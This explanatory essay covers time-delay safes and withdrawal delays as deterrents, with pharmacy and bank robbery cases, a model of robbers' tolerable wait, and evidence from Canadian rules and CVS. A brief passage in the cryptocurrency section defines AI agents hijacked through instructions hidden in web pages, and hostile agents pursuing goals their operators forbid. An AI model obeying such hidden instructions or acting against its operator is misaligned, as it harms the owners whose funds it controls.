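# Time-delay safes and withdrawal delays as deterrents to attackers

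## What is a deterrent delay, and how does it differ from other waiting periods?

A time-delay safe stays shut for a set number of minutes after someone enters the correct code. Banks, shops and pharmacies use these safes mainly against armed robbery, and cryptocurrency companies apply the same idea to withdrawals. In Richmond Hill, Ontario, two masked people, one with a knife, went behind a pharmacy counter and demanded cash. The pharmacist told them the safe was on a time delay and would not open yet. Global News, citing police, reported that the two fled with nothing and hurt nobody.

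A deterrent delay is a fixed wait before anyone can reach the valuables, long enough that an attacker who knows about it prefers not to attack. The delay on the Richmond Hill safe did not deter the two robbers, who had already come in with a knife, presumably because they did not know about it or did not believe in it. It was still useful because it drove them off. When a delay does deter an attack, there is no incident for the police to describe. So although news reports of foiled robberies are fair evidence of how robbers react when they encounter a wait, they are poor evidence of how many robberies a known wait prevents.

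### Four things a wait can do

Many waiting periods have nothing to do with robbers, such as those that let an owner correct a mistake. Others can give a defender time to notice an attack and intervene, expose the attacker to risk, or prevent the key holder from complying immediately with the attacker's demands.

A delay that lets people correct their own mistakes is useful even when there is no attacker. For example, an email program that holds each message for half a minute before sending it lets the writer take back one addressed to the wrong person. The usefulness of such a delay depends on how long people usually need to notice the mistake and whether they can still cancel when they do.

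Designers of guarded sites use barriers to delay an intruder while other people assess the alarm and intervene. *Access Denial Systems* (Kane and Kodlick, 1983), written at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, divides a security system into detection, assessment, access delay and response. This kind of delay works regardless of what the intruder believes, provided the barrier holds after detection for longer than assessment and response take together. If guards need two minutes to assess an alarm and eight more to arrive, the barrier must hold for more than ten minutes to protect the valuables.

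Exposure deters entirely through what the attacker believes. On 10 April 2026 two hooded robbers with a pistol, wearing reflective jackets to pass as builders, burst into a BBVA bank branch in La Cala de Mijas, in southern Spain, and told the staff to enter the safe's code. The delay kept the safe shut, customers started screaming at them, and they left empty-handed on their motorcycle. The Olive Press' *Armed robbers disguised as builders storm bank* (2026) attributes their flight to fear that the police would arrive while they waited. The police had yet to identify the pair, so this is a guess from their behaviour, and the screaming may have mattered as much as the delay. The two are hard to separate because every extra minute inside gives someone another chance to scream, telephone or walk in.

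An armed robber ordinarily gets into a safe by frightening someone who can open it, but during a deterrent delay nobody in the building can, even with the code. ABC11's *CVS adds time-delay safes in NC stores to prevent opioid robberies* reports that pharmacists at the chain's North Carolina stores have a code, but the safe still does not open immediately. In North Salt Lake, Utah, a gunman demanded the opioid painkiller OxyContin from a pharmacy that had recently been robbed of it three times. Staff told him that they could not get into the safe, which would have taken 30 minutes to open. He grew angry, demanded the drug again, heard the same answer and ran, as Adams reported for the broadcaster KSL. Staff need not mention the delay. In Chemist & Druggist's *Man with silver revolver attempts to raid pharmacy*, the man left a Birmingham shop with nothing after staff told him only that they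 could not access the safe.

### What the attacker expects

Exposure and inability can both deter a robber before an attack begins, because he can foresee them. Exposure depends partly on intervention, since a wait is risky only if somebody may come. But the risk of arrest during a wait keeps a robber away only if he has heard of the wait and thinks somebody will come, whereas guards who catch a thief at the fence protect the valuables whether or not he expected them. Inability also deters a robber only if he believes beforehand that the pharmacist can't open the safe right away.

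Pharmacies that want their safes to deter robbers therefore advertise them. *Time-Delayed Safes*, the rules of Ontario's pharmacy regulator, the Ontario College of Pharmacists, requires a sign at every public entrance and another in or beside the dispensary. The college says the safes and signs are meant to deter thieves "from entering the pharmacy at all". In the Alberta College of Pharmacy's *An effective deterrent* (2022), David Green, an Edmonton police detective, reasons that a robber who knows he will have to wait will probably not try. This is a detective's judgement, published by a regulator that was making the safes compulsory, and it assumes that robbers look for signs before choosing a pharmacy.

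Some robbers check a shop's security before they go in. Southland, which then owned the 7-Eleven convenience stores, interviewed hundreds of convicted store robbers. According to Security Magazine's *Big Gulp, but Don’t Swallow Convenience Store Robberies* (2013), the company learned that robbers ride back and forth past a shop and look it over from the street first, and it concluded that security should be visible. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Summary of Responses to Pharmacy Robbery*, a guide for police, is less optimistic about signs. It says they are likely to sway people who calculate risks relatively carefully, but that in other settings signs and similar measures have had little effect on crime when used alone.

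These measures are based on situational crime prevention, a theory that the criminologist Ronald Clarke and his colleagues at the British Home Office developed around 1980. It focuses on changing the setting so that a particular robbery takes more effort, carries more risk or brings less reward, rather than on what makes someone a robber. Southland moved its cash registers to the front, where passers-by could see them, and built shops without parking at the back, where robbers liked to leave their cars. It cut the reward by keeping very little cash in the till and having clerks drop the rest through a slot into a time-release safe. A delay affects effort, risk and reward because the robber has to stay longer, is at risk for as long as he stays, and can quickly take only what is outside the safe. Longer prison sentences seem less effective. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing,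 many studies suggest that they do not prevent crime, mainly because offenders think they are unlikely to be arrested.

How long a wait has to be depends on what it is for. The Ontario rule sets a minimum of five minutes. An average pharmacy robbery takes less than two minutes, and some take under 35 seconds, according to the Ontario Pharmacists Association's *Time delay Safes in Community Pharmacies* (2023). The pharmacist therefore cannot hand over the narcotics in the time that most robbers allow themselves. The delay gives the police a chance to intervene only where they can arrive within five minutes. Five minutes may be far too short for correcting a mistake. A delay on a large money transfer might have to last a day, so that an owner who is asleep when the request goes in can wake, see it and cancel.

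Deterring robbers can also conflict with catching them. Times Colonist's *Man tried to steal drugs from Nanaimo pharmacy* describes a man in British Columbia who passed the pharmacist a note claiming that he had a gun and demanding opioids. He fled when he heard about the time delay, and officers responded immediately but could not find him. The delay protected the drugs but did not help the police arrest him, and may have made an arrest less likely. Posting a notice about the delay on the door helps keep robbers away, but an owner who wants them caught has reason to keep quiet about it so that they stay.

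### How a time-delay lock works

A time-delay lock opens only after a set wait has passed since someone entered the correct code. The sequence is much the same in older dial locks and newer electronic ones:

1. The user enters the code. A valid code starts a timer, and the bolt stays where it is.
2. The wait runs its full length.
3. An opening window follows, a short period in which the user can finish opening the door, often by entering a code again.
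4. If nobody opens the door in that window, the lock returns to its starting state and the user has to begin again with the code and the wait.

Dunckel's *Holdup Delay Locks* (1988) gives the wait on combination dials as 4 to 30 minutes, usually 15, with a grace period of 2 to 3 minutes for the last turn of the dial, which draws back the bolt. Electronic locks allow a wider range. According to Sargent & Greenleaf's *6124, 6125 Multiple-User Mode Reference Guide* (2020), the owner can choose any delay from 1 to 99 minutes, and the opening window is 2 minutes by default. dormakaba's *How to Set Time Delay and Delayed Opening Window* gives the same range of delays, with a window of 1 to 20 minutes for the user to re-enter the code.

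The window is the weak point in the cycle. Dunckel warned that inattentive staff give anyone nearby easy access to the safe during this grace period, and that robbers who can watch the routine can plan around it. The remedies were to keep the safe out of public view, to have staff give no hint of how long the delay lasts, or to use two safes, a convenient one for daily business and a delayed one out of sight. Businesses can still advertise the lock, as many already did in 1988, because a robber can know about the delay without knowing when it ends.

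A robber might order the manager to switch the delay off. On the Sargent & Greenleaf locks, the manager can shorten an existing delay or set it to zero only during an opening window, so the robber would still have to wait out the delay first. The same locks offer an optional override code that ends the wait early, and the owner can put it under the control of one person or two. If such a code might exist, a robber has some reason to think that the staff are lying when they say they cannot open the safe. Ontario bans override codes, keys and every other bypass. CVS Health's *Preventing Pharmacy Diversion with Time Delay Safes* (2019), in which the company reports fewer robberies at stores with such safes, states that nobody can override the delay.

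Some locks combine the wait with a silent alarm. A Sargent & Greenleaf user under threat raises the last digit of the code by one, entering 246813 instead of 246812. The lock behaves as usual while an additional module signals the alarm company. *Electronic Combination Lock with Time Delay Feature to Control Opening*, a patent specification from the early 1990s for a lock by the Mas-Hamilton Group of Kentucky, describes a similar system. The alarm goes out before the delay begins, so police have the whole wait in which to respond. The user must then enter a second code during the opening window. A wrong entry brings a penalty period, and a second wrong entry sends the user back to the start. The inventors treated it as common knowledge that the delay would make many robbers give up because of the added risk of arrest. The lock therefore combines intervention, exposure and inability.

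A time lock differs from a time-delay lock in that no code can open it before a preset hour. Its countdown starts when someone sets it, typically at closing time, and a later request for access doesn't affect it. ULC's *Timelocks*, a Canadian standard, requires a maximum setting of at least 120 hours, enough to cover a long weekend. It lists "burglary, robbery or other coercive actions" as the dangers, and banks were already worried about coercion when they adopted time locks in the nineteenth century. A time lock suits a vault that nobody needs until morning, but a pharmacist who fills prescriptions all day needs a lock that opens on request after a delay. Both everyday and technical usage blur the distinction. The American standard, ULSE's *Delayed-Action Timelocks* (1999), includes devices with a factory-set minimum delay of five minutes, and KSL's report called the 30-minute lock in Utah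 a timelock.

### Cryptocurrency and AI agents

Cryptocurrency consists of entries in a shared ledger that a network of computers maintains. Anyone who has the private key to some coins, a long secret number, can sign a transfer of them. The network checks that the signature is valid, but not who signed or why. Once the network has confirmed the transfer, no bank or other central office can reverse it. The recipient may return the coins, or a company may freeze them, as the issuers of some dollar-pegged coins can. For most coins, though, the only dependable time to stop a theft is before the transfer.

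A wallet is the software or device that keeps the keys. Exchanges, the companies that trade coins and store them for customers, pay withdrawals at once from a hot wallet, which is connected to the internet. They usually keep most of their coins in offline wallets, whose keys stay on machines without a connection, so that breaking into the company's network does not give an intruder the keys to all the coins. A withdrawal delay is a wait between the request to move coins and their release. An exchange can impose one on its customers' accounts, or an owner can build one into the conditions for spending the coins, as in arrangements called vaults.

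An exchange's withdrawal delay can serve all four purposes too. A customer who pasted in the wrong address can cancel, if the system allows it, and the exchange's staff can look into a strange request. A kidnapper has to hold the victim for longer, and the victim cannot pay on the spot. However, a thief using a stolen password from another country doesn't have to wait at the scene, so the delay may do little to deter him.

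The attacker may also work through an AI agent, or be one. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks, such as making payments, with little supervision. A hijacked agent is one whose actions are steered by an outside attacker, for instance through instructions hidden in a web page that it reads. A hostile agent pursues a goal that its operator forbids, with no outside attacker steering it.

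## How long will an attacker wait?

To deter an attacker, a delay has to be longer than his tolerable exposure, the longest wait he would still think worthwhile. Economists have studied something similar, how long robbers stay in banks. Their best data come from Italy, which had about 3,000 bank robberies a year in the mid-2000s, roughly as many as the rest of Europe combined.

*Optimizing Criminal Behaviour and the Disutility of Prison* (Mastrobuoni and Rivers, 2018) uses the forms that branch managers had to fill in after every robbery from 2005 to 2007. The managers recorded the takings and the duration in minutes, which they could check against camera footage. The 4,969 robberies in the study lasted 4.27 minutes on average and brought in about €16,000, or €8,700 per robber. About 62% were over within three minutes, and about 5% lasted more than ten. Police made an arrest in 6.6% of cases,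 and about three-fifths of those arrests took place during the robbery.

Most of these robbers were emptying tills. The economists left out the 4.3% of robberies that lasted more than half an hour, because those robbers had probably gone for the vault. The remaining data therefore show what a minute of exposure is worth to a robber, but we have to infer from that how long he would wait for a safe to open.

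### When a robber leaves the tills

Each extra minute at the tills brings more cash and another chance that the police will arrive. The hazard rate is the chance that someone catches or stops the robber in the next minute, given that nobody has done so yet. Mastrobuoni and Rivers assume that he leaves when

expected gain from the next minute = hazard rate × (haul so far + disutility of prison)

The disutility of prison is the sum the robber would pay to avoid the sentence he expects. The haul so far is on the right-hand side because he loses that too if the police arrest him. In the model, the gain per minute and the hazard rate are constant throughout the robbery, and he leaves because the haul he could lose keeps growing.

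Suppose a robber has collected €16,000, another minute would bring him €1,400, and the hazard rate is 2% a minute. If he chooses to leave at that moment, then 1,400 = 0.02 × (16,000 + D), so his disutility of prison, D, is €54,000. The €1,400 is the average gain from an extra minute, according to Quartz's report on the study. The 2% is an illustrative figure from the middle of the range, 1% to 3% a minute, on which Mastrobuoni (2011) plotted the hazard in *Optimizing Behavior During Bank Robberies*, an earlier analysis of the Italian data.

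Mastrobuoni and Rivers made this calculation for every robbery, after estimating the haul and the hazard that each robber could expect from his methods and his choice of bank. A security guard was associated with a hazard about 50% higher, while working in a group or wearing a mask was associated with one about 40% lower. The robbers' median disutility of prison was about €285,000, far more than in the example, and it ranged from about €40,000 at the 5th percentile to nearly €2 million at the 95th.

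More able robbers were more averse to prison. The economists could not observe ability directly, so they inferred that a robber was more able if he took more money and escaped arrest more often than his methods and targets would predict. A difference in ability that doubled the haul per minute was associated with a 115% higher disutility of prison, perhaps because a successful robber loses more income while in prison.

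The size of these estimates is much less certain than their ranking. The median in the earlier paper was only about €44,500, and two modelling choices probably explain much of the gap. The earlier paper allowed for a sum that robbers collect however briefly they stay, so an extra minute added only about €1,400, and its risk of arrest, about 2% a minute, included arrests made after the robbery. The later study assumed that the haul grows in proportion to time, which makes a minute worth about €3,700 on average, and counted only arrests inside the bank, a risk of roughly 0.9% a minute. Robbers in the later study were therefore giving up more money to avoid a smaller risk, which implies a much greater dread of prison.

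### From the tills to the safe

A time-delay safe pays nothing until it opens, so the robber has to decide whether the whole wait is worth it. Let V be the prize, D his loss if the police arrest him, c the fixed cost of mounting the attack, h the hazard rate per minute and T the delay in minutes. If the hazard rate is constant, his chance of lasting until the safe opens is e^(−hT). His expected profit is

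V e^(−hT) − D (1 − e^(−hT)) − c

The first term is the prize multiplied by the chance that he is still there to take it. The second is his loss from arrest multiplied by the chance that the police reach him first. The attack pays only if the total is above zero, which means that

e^(−hT) (V + D) > D + c

Taking logarithms and dividing by h gives the condition on the delay:

T < (1/h) ln((V + D)/(D + c))

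The right-hand side is the robber's tolerable exposure. It is about 13 minutes for the robber in the example, with V = €16,000, D = €54,000, no fixed cost and a hazard rate of 2% a minute. His chance of arrest by then is 23%, and his expected gain and expected loss are both about €12,300. The table changes one of these illustrative values at a time and keeps the fixed cost at zero.

| Prize | Loss if arrested | Hazard rate per minute | Tolerable exposure |
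|---|---|---|---|
| €16,000 | €54,000 | 2% | 13 minutes |
| €160,000 | €54,000 | 2% | 69 minutes |
| €16,000 | €285,000 | 2% | under 3 minutes |
| €16,000 | €54,000 | 5.2% | 5 minutes |
| €16,000 | €54,000 | 0.1% | 4 hours 20 minutes |

A prize ten times larger makes the robber willing to wait about five times as long. When the prize is small compared with the loss from arrest, the longest wait a robber will accept grows almost in proportion to the prize, so a shop that halves the contents of its safe nearly halves that wait. The growth slows for very large prizes, and at a hazard rate of 2% per minute, each doubling of the prize adds about 35 minutes.

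In the fourth row, a five-minute delay, the minimum in Ontario's pharmacies, deters this robber only if he expects a hazard rate of at least 5.2% a minute, more than five times the rate at which Italian police caught robbers inside banks. If a guard raised the hazard from 2% to 3%, the robber would still be willing to wait almost nine minutes. A short delay therefore deters a robber only if an alarm brings someone quickly, the safe holds little, or the robber is unusually afraid of prison.

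Having an accomplice may only slightly shorten the time a robber should be willing to wait. If two robbers share the €16,000, each gains only €8,000, and at a hazard rate of 2% neither should wait more than seven minutes. But if working together also cuts the hazard by 40%, as the Italian figures suggest it might, they can wait between 11 and 12 minutes, nearly as long as a robber working alone.

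More able robbers will wait less time for the same money. Suppose the robber in the example were able enough to collect twice as much per minute at the tills. On the Italian estimates, his disutility of prison would be 115% higher and his hazard rate about 14% lower. The higher disutility outweighs the lower risk of arrest, so he would wait only seven and a half minutes for the same €16,000. A ten-minute delay would therefore deter him but not the less able robber.

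### How much to trust the 13 minutes

The 13-minute estimate depends less on the assumed 2% hazard rate than it seems to. If the rate had been 1%, the same decision to leave the tills would imply a disutility of €124,000 and a tolerable exposure of 12 minutes. At 3%, the tolerable exposure would be 14 minutes. The robber's decision to give up another €1,400 implies how much money he would require for each minute of exposure, and at that rate €16,000 covers 11 or 12 minutes. If he gave up €3,700, as the later study's assumption of a proportional haul implies, he would require more per minute and would wait only about four and a half minutes for the same €16,000. The most important unknown is therefore how much money robbers give up by leaving when they do.

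Conditions in mid-2000s Italy were also unusually favorable to bank robbers. In the United States, according to Mastrobuoni and Rivers, police arrested 33% of bank robbers on the day of the crime, the average haul was much smaller and sentences were longer. These differences would shorten the time a robber was willing to wait. Bank robbery has since become rare in Italy, with only 51 cases in 2024, according to *nel 2024 rapine in calo del 36,3%* (2025), a press release from ABI, the country's banking association. A bank union official told BlogSicilia that just over half of the attempts in 2023 failed and that the average haul was €46,500. For that amount, the robber in the example would wait 31 minutes, but the few people who still rob Italian banks may be very different from him.

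### When the tolerable exposure has no limit

The tolerable exposure grows without bound as the hazard rate falls towards zero. At 0.1% a minute, the robber in the example would wait more than four hours, and if nobody could ever catch him, he would wait as long as necessary. The formula leaves out costs that grow during the wait, such as a lookout's hourly pay. Even with no risk of arrest, a robber paying €100 an hour would have no reason to wait more than 160 hours for a €16,000 prize.

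The tolerable exposure also grows without bound if the loss from arrest and the fixed cost both fall to zero, but either one is enough to keep it finite. An attacker who would lose nothing if arrested but has to spend €100 on the attack would wait a little over four hours for €16,000 at a hazard rate of 2% a minute. If he didn't have to spend anything either, he might as well try whatever the delay, because even a tiny chance of success is worth having. Few armed bank robbers are in that position, but a thief working by computer from another country may be close to it.

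### Does the hazard stay constant?

The Italian figures give some support to a constant hazard rate. Including arrests made after the robbery, police caught about 1.7% of robbers for each minute spent in the bank during the first five minutes, 1.2% a minute from the sixth to the tenth and 1.3% a minute from the eleventh to the twentieth. However, the robbers who stayed longest may have been those least likely to be caught, for instance because nobody had raised the alarm. The hazard could then rise over time for each robber and still look constant across all of them.

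A robber waiting for a safe to open probably faces a hazard that rises over time, because the police need time to arrive. Suppose that staff press a silent alarm at once and the nearest patrol car is about eight minutes away. The hazard might be 0.5% a minute for the first eight minutes and 20% a minute after that. The formula still works if the hazards for each minute are added together. The attack is worthwhile as long as the total stays below ln((V + D)/(D + c)), which is 0.26 in the example. The robber reaches that total after about nine minutes, so a ten-minute delay would deter him, but a five-minute delay would end before he was in much danger.

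How the hazard changes over time also affects whether a robber gives up halfway. At the tills, he has more to lose with every minute, so he has more reason to leave. At a safe, if the hazard is constant, the prize stays the same while the remaining wait gets shorter, so a robber who was right to start waiting has even more reason to continue. The delay then has to deter him before he comes in or when the staff tell him how long it will take. The gunman in North Salt Lake who fled when faced with a 30-minute delay fits this pattern. But if the hazard jumps after eight minutes, a robber who had not expected the police so soon may leave just before they arrive.

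### Do robbers calculate?

The Italian study cannot show whether robbers weigh money against risk, because it assumes that they do. Mastrobuoni and Rivers inferred each robber's fear of prison from the time he spent in the bank, and some level of fear can explain almost any length of stay.

Some of the results don't fit that assumption well. In the earlier paper, about 10% of robberies implied a negative disutility of prison, as if the robbers wanted to go there. Mastrobuoni suggested that they might have expected more cash than they got. The later model rules out negative values by design, but once Mastrobuoni and Rivers allowed for arrests after the robbery, the money alone could not explain why a typical robber had gone in. They had to add a fixed reward for committing the crime, worth at least €12,782 on average, or about one and a half times a robber's usual haul. They interpret this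 reward as the rush of a violent act. It could equally mean that robbers underestimate the risk, or that the model exaggerates how much they mind prison.

For a deterrent delay, the size of the sum matters more than the explanation for it. If the robber in the example gets €12,800 worth of excitement whether or not the safe opens, he will tolerate about 26 minutes of exposure, twice as long as without it. The fixed reward also affects the study's predictions about punishment. If robbers discount the future heavily, the main model, taken literally, implies that sentences only 3% longer would stop half of all bank robberies. Mastrobuoni and Rivers point out that the fixed reward would make robbers harder to deter than this.

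There is better evidence that many robbers plan and have experience. Mastrobuoni and Rivers cite interviews with almost 500 robbers, most of whom had decided whether to carry a gun by weighing its usefulness against the longer sentence for carrying one. In court records from Turin, more than two-thirds of convicted bank robbers had earlier convictions for similar crimes. But a robber can plan without calculating anything like the formula. He may follow a rule, such as leaving within two minutes, that he learned from others or from a film. A known delay of five minutes would deter him however much the safe contained, so the formula would overestimate how long he would wait.

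The formula can partly account for desperation. To someone in opioid withdrawal, the drugs in a pharmacy safe may be worth far more than their street price, and a prison sentence may seem remote. Mastrobuoni and Rivers cite an estimate that Italian offenders discount the future by about a quarter a year, so a year in prison that begins three years from now matters about 40% as much to them as one that begins today. A high V and a low D both lengthen the exposure a robber will tolerate, so a pharmacy that faces such robbers needs a longer delay than the street price of its stock would suggest.

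A drunk or drugged robber may not weigh the risk of waiting against the reward. He might run at the first refusal or stay until the police arrive, and lengthening the delay from 10 minutes to 20 would not change his decision to come in. The lock can then only keep him out of the safe until the delay ends.

### Do robbers know the risk?

Even a robber who calculates needs to estimate the hazard rate, and he can learn little about it from experience. Most robberies end without an arrest, so someone who has got away with ten short ones could be facing a hazard of 1% a minute or 3%. With D fixed at €54,000, a hazard of 1% would justify waiting 26 minutes for €16,000, while 3% would justify waiting less than nine.

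*Police Disruption and Performance* (Mastrobuoni, 2019) tested whether police presence raises the chance of arrest and whether robbers notice when it changes. The study covered 2,167 robberies of businesses in and around Milan, in a period ending in June 2011. Two police forces patrol the city and exchange districts about every six hours. When there are too few cars, the outgoing officers have to drive back to headquarters in the centre to hand over their cars, which can leave outlying districts without a patrol for several minutes.

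Police made an arrest in 9.1% of the robberies that took place within 15 minutes of a shift change and in 14.8% of the others. The drop came from businesses more than 15 minutes' drive from headquarters, as one would expect if missing patrols were the cause. The statistical evidence for this difference between near and distant businesses is fairly weak, with a p-value of about 5% in one analysis and close to 10% in another. Still, the timing and the geography both suggest that nearby patrols lead to more arrests. The same ten-minute delay may be much riskier for a robber in the centre of Milan than on its outskirts, and riskier at noon than at one o'clock, when the shifts change.

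The robbers do not seem to have noticed the gaps in patrols during shift changes, even though police linked about 70% of the robberies to serial offenders. They were no more likely to choose distant businesses during shift changes than at other times, and those who had once struck during a shift change were no more likely to do so again. The gaps were hard to predict, since they depended on when and where police cars ran short. Mastrobuoni also estimates that extra patrols reduce robbery mainly because police lock up people who would have robbed again, and much less because they deter others. That estimate is rough, since the police would not tell him how many cars were on patrol.

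Whether an attack seems worthwhile depends on the robber's estimate of the hazard rate h. If a bank halves the police response time to its alarm and nobody outside hears of it, more robbers may go to prison, but the next one will be willing to wait just as long as before.

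## Did time-delay safes reduce robberies?

Police can count robberies before and after shops install time-delay safes, even though robbers may not weigh risk the way the model assumes. The most careful count comes from British Columbia. After the province's regulator made such safes compulsory in 2015, pharmacy robberies in Vancouver fell by more than 80% relative to their earlier trend. Reported falls elsewhere are similar in size, but most of those figures come from police forces, regulators and companies that had promoted the safes, and most are measured from a year with exceptionally many robberies.

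### British Columbia's rule

From 15 September 2015, the College of Pharmacists of British Columbia required community pharmacies to keep their narcotics in a locked metal safe with a time delay of at least five minutes. Pharmacies also needed cameras, motion sensors in the dispensary, and signs about the cameras, the safe and the limited stock of drugs that robbers want. Some had to add a monitored alarm and physical barriers. Existing pharmacies had three years to comply.

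Researchers evaluated the rule with monthly police counts of pharmacy robberies in four regions. The Vancouver counts began in 2001 and the others in 2006, and all of them ended in April 2017. The researchers used negative binomial regression, a method for counts of rare events that vary more than pure chance would make them. In simplified form, the model for each region was

log(expected robberies in a month) = smooth trend + season + days in the month + β × (after the rule) + γ × (months since the rule)

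"After the rule" is 0 before the rule took effect and 1 from then on, so β measures a sudden drop and γ a change in the slope. Economists call this a structural break test. For Vancouver, e^β was 0.167, so robberies immediately fell to about a sixth of what the earlier trend predicted, a drop of 83%. Rerunning the model without the variables that were not statistically significant gave a drop of 94%.

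The results elsewhere were weaker. In the Interior, robberies fell by about 20% a month after the rule, which was statistically significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5% level. In the Lower Mainland around Vancouver, the full model showed no significant effect, and a decline of about 20% a month appeared only after the researchers removed other variables. Removing variables this way can make a result look stronger than it is, because the researchers use the same data to choose the variables and to test them. A fall of 20% a month would also compound to 93% in a year, but robberies in the Lower Mainland did not settle near zero as they did in Vancouver and the Interior, so the estimate is better evidence that robberies fell than of how far they fell. On Vancouver Island the researchers found no effect, probably because there were too few robberies to detect one.

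All four regions were under the same rule, so there was no true control group. The closest comparison was robbery overall, which had been falling steadily in Vancouver since 1998, even as pharmacy robberies rose after 2006. A general decline in robbery therefore does not explain the sudden drop at pharmacies. Local police leaders also told the researchers that no change in policing could explain the drop.

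The timing is harder to explain. The counts end 17 months before the deadline for existing pharmacies, and the model uses the date of the rule, not the number of safes in place. If the safes themselves stopped the robberies, the number would probably have fallen gradually as pharmacies installed them, but Vancouver's fell abruptly. Many pharmacies may have complied early, or robbers may have heard of the rule and assumed that every pharmacy had a safe. The fall may also have begun before the rule, since Vancouver's six-monthly counts seem to turn down in 2014. The researchers attribute the peak before that downturn mainly to two unusual months, April and July 2013.

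Illicit fentanyl, a powerful opioid, was also reaching the province's drug markets at about this time, and people who could buy it had less need for stolen pills. The researchers doubt that fentanyl caused the drop, because the overdose crisis worsened sharply only about a year after the rule and because most pharmacies stock fentanyl too, so dealers would still have wanted to rob them. The second argument is weak, because a dealer who can buy fentanyl cheaply has little reason to rob a pharmacy for it.

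The researchers also could not separate the effect of the safes from that of the other measures. Older evidence suggests that the cameras and alarms did not account for most of the effect. *Multistate Study of Convenience Store Robberies* (Wellford, MacDonald and colleagues, 1997), a report to the US Justice Department, describes a test from the early 1980s in which Crow and Erickson installed cameras and silent alarms in convenience stores in New Orleans and Columbus and publicly announced it. Over a year, robberies there did not differ significantly from those in comparison stores in Baton Rouge and Dayton. The test had only about 30 stores per city and no random assignment, so it gives only modest support for crediting the safes in British Columbia.

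### Alberta and Ontario

Alberta made time-delay safes compulsory in pharmacies on 1 July 2022, after a surge in robberies. Edmonton had 25 pharmacy robberies in 2021 by 20 April, more than in 2019 and 2020 combined, according to the Alberta College of Pharmacy's *Protect your pharmacy team members and patients* (2021). By January 2023, Edmonton was reporting none and Calgary an 80% fall, according to a Toronto police release in Blue Line's *Time-delayed safes for securing narcotics now fully implemented in all community pharmacies* (2024). The release does not specify the period these results cover. It also reports that robberies in British Columbia fell from 36 in 2013/14 to two in 2016/17, but that comparison starts more than a year before the province's rule.

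Ontario's regulator announced its own rule in March 2023, and by April 2024 all of the province's community pharmacies, about 4,900, had reported using the safes. Toronto police then announced that the city had seen 10 pharmacy robberies so far that year, down from 60 by the same time in 2023. CP24's *Police say pharmacy robberies plummeted in Toronto after this special safe* (2024) also gives totals of 49 for 2021 and 123 for 2022, and Global News (2024) gives 94 for all of 2023. The table uses subtraction to show when robberies fell, and treats the police comparison as covering January to March, as the Ontario College of Pharmacists does.

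| Period | Pharmacy robberies in Toronto | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 49 | 4 |
| 2022 | 123 | 10 |
| January to March 2023 | 60 | 20 |
| April to December 2023 | 34 | 4 |
| January to March 2024 | 10 | 3 |

Nearly all of the fall came in the months right after the announcement, when many pharmacies probably had no safe yet. The association representing Ontario's pharmacists described a grace period for adapting or replacing old safes, according to CTV News' *Recent pharmacy robberies in Waterloo region renewing concerns*. As in Vancouver, robberies dropped faster than expected if each safe protected only the pharmacy that owned it. News of the rule may have deterred robbers from pharmacies in general, or other events may have removed the robbers.

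In one such event, Toronto police arrested 10 people over 26 violent pharmacy robberies in the Toronto area between 8 December 2022 and 10 February 2023, according to an earlier CP24 report. That group alone cannot explain the fall. Even if all 26 robberies had happened within the city in early 2023, the other 34 that quarter would still be three times the average for the quarters that followed. But the arrests may have discouraged other robbers, and police were also advising pharmacies to install better cameras and panic alarms.

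In Peel, west of Toronto, pharmacy robberies rose 234% in 2021 and another 400% in 2022, then fell 59% in 2023 and 75% in 2024, according to Peel Regional Police's *Crime Prevention Week* (2025). In roughly the first ten months of 2025, three-quarters of attempted robberies failed, which suggests that the safes often stop robbers they did not deter. The police did not publish the number of attempts, so it is unclear from this figure whether fewer people were trying. Robbers still succeed at some pharmacies that have the safes. In insauga's *New safes meant to prevent drug robberies won't stop everyone*, a pharmacist in Mississauga, which is in Peel, said she knew of a couple of such cases.

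### CVS in Indianapolis

The American pharmacy chain CVS installed its first time-delay safes in 2015, in 158 stores in and around Indianapolis, and reported 70% fewer pharmacy robberies there within a year. It gave no counts and no comparison with other pharmacies. CVS had chosen the safes and was extending them to other states, so it had an interest in a good result.

The company's statements also differ. In 2019 CVS Health described the 70% as the decline since 2015 and credited the safes "in combination with other measures". A later statement, printed in CBS News' *CVS Installs Time-Delay Safes At All Illinois Pharmacy Locations*, put the decline at 70% within the first year and 50% since installation. Some of the effect may have worn off, or the figures may measure different things, since the 70% refers to pharmacy robberies "in that market" and the 50% to robberies at CVS stores.

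Indianapolis was in a crime wave when the safes arrived. Indiana had 168 pharmacy robberies in 2015, twice as many as the year before, according to Campus Safety's *Indiana Pharmacy Robberies Increase Amid Stronger Restrictions on Opioid Prescriptions* (2017). Fox News reported that officials thought the state's limits on opioid prescriptions, which began in 2013, had pushed some people who misused the drugs into robbing pharmacies. Walgreens, the other large chain, had already put time-delay safes into its Indiana stores, yet robberies were still climbing the following year, according to the Partnership to End Addiction's *Indiana Leads Country in Pharmacy Robberies*. One chain's safes did not stop the wave, but they may still have worked at Walgreens, because the rise may have happened at other pharmacies.

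Police and prosecutors were acting at the same time. The Indianapolis Business Journal reported that federal and local investigators had secured indictments against 35 people for 62 of the robberies. A police lieutenant said that juveniles had committed 85% of the city's pharmacy robberies in 2015, and that adult dealers had recruited them with cash and gifts. Removing a few such dealers could prevent many robberies. CVS and Walgreens had also put armed guards in some stores. In 2017, when robberies fell further, Indiana Public Media's *Indiana On Track For Dramatic Drop In Pharmacy Robberies* (2017) reported that a spokesman for the federal prosecutor credited a new approach to prosecution. Like CVS with its safes, the prosecutor's office had reason to credit its own work.

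### Falling back from a peak

Suppose 100 pharmacies each have a 10% chance of a robbery every year, whatever their owners do. In the first year robbers hit about ten, and those ten owners buy safes. Each of the ten still has a 10% chance in the second year, so the expected number of robberies among them is one. Robberies at these pharmacies would fall by about 90%, although the safes did nothing. This is regression to the mean. An extreme result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one because the extreme result was partly luck.

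Real pharmacies differ in risk, so luck would produce a smaller fall than this. In 2015, robbers struck 24 pharmacies in Marion County, which contains Indianapolis, at least three times each. Figures in the Daily Herald (2016) imply that these pharmacies accounted for 83 of the county's 132 robberies, far more than if every shop had faced the same risk. But luck can matter a lot for a single shop. Robbers hit the Mississauga pharmacist's store twice within three days in April 2022, and she told insauga that none had come back since, so almost any security measure she bought that May would have seemed to work.

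A regulator that acts after a city's worst year chooses its starting point in much the same way. Chance alone would almost never double Indiana's robberies from 84 in 2014 to 168, so something real must have driven the wave. But a wave can also end for reasons unrelated to safes, such as the arrest of the dealers behind it. A return to the 2014 level would have halved robberies, and in 2016 they fell slightly further, to 78. The end of the wave could therefore account for much of CVS's 70% drop.

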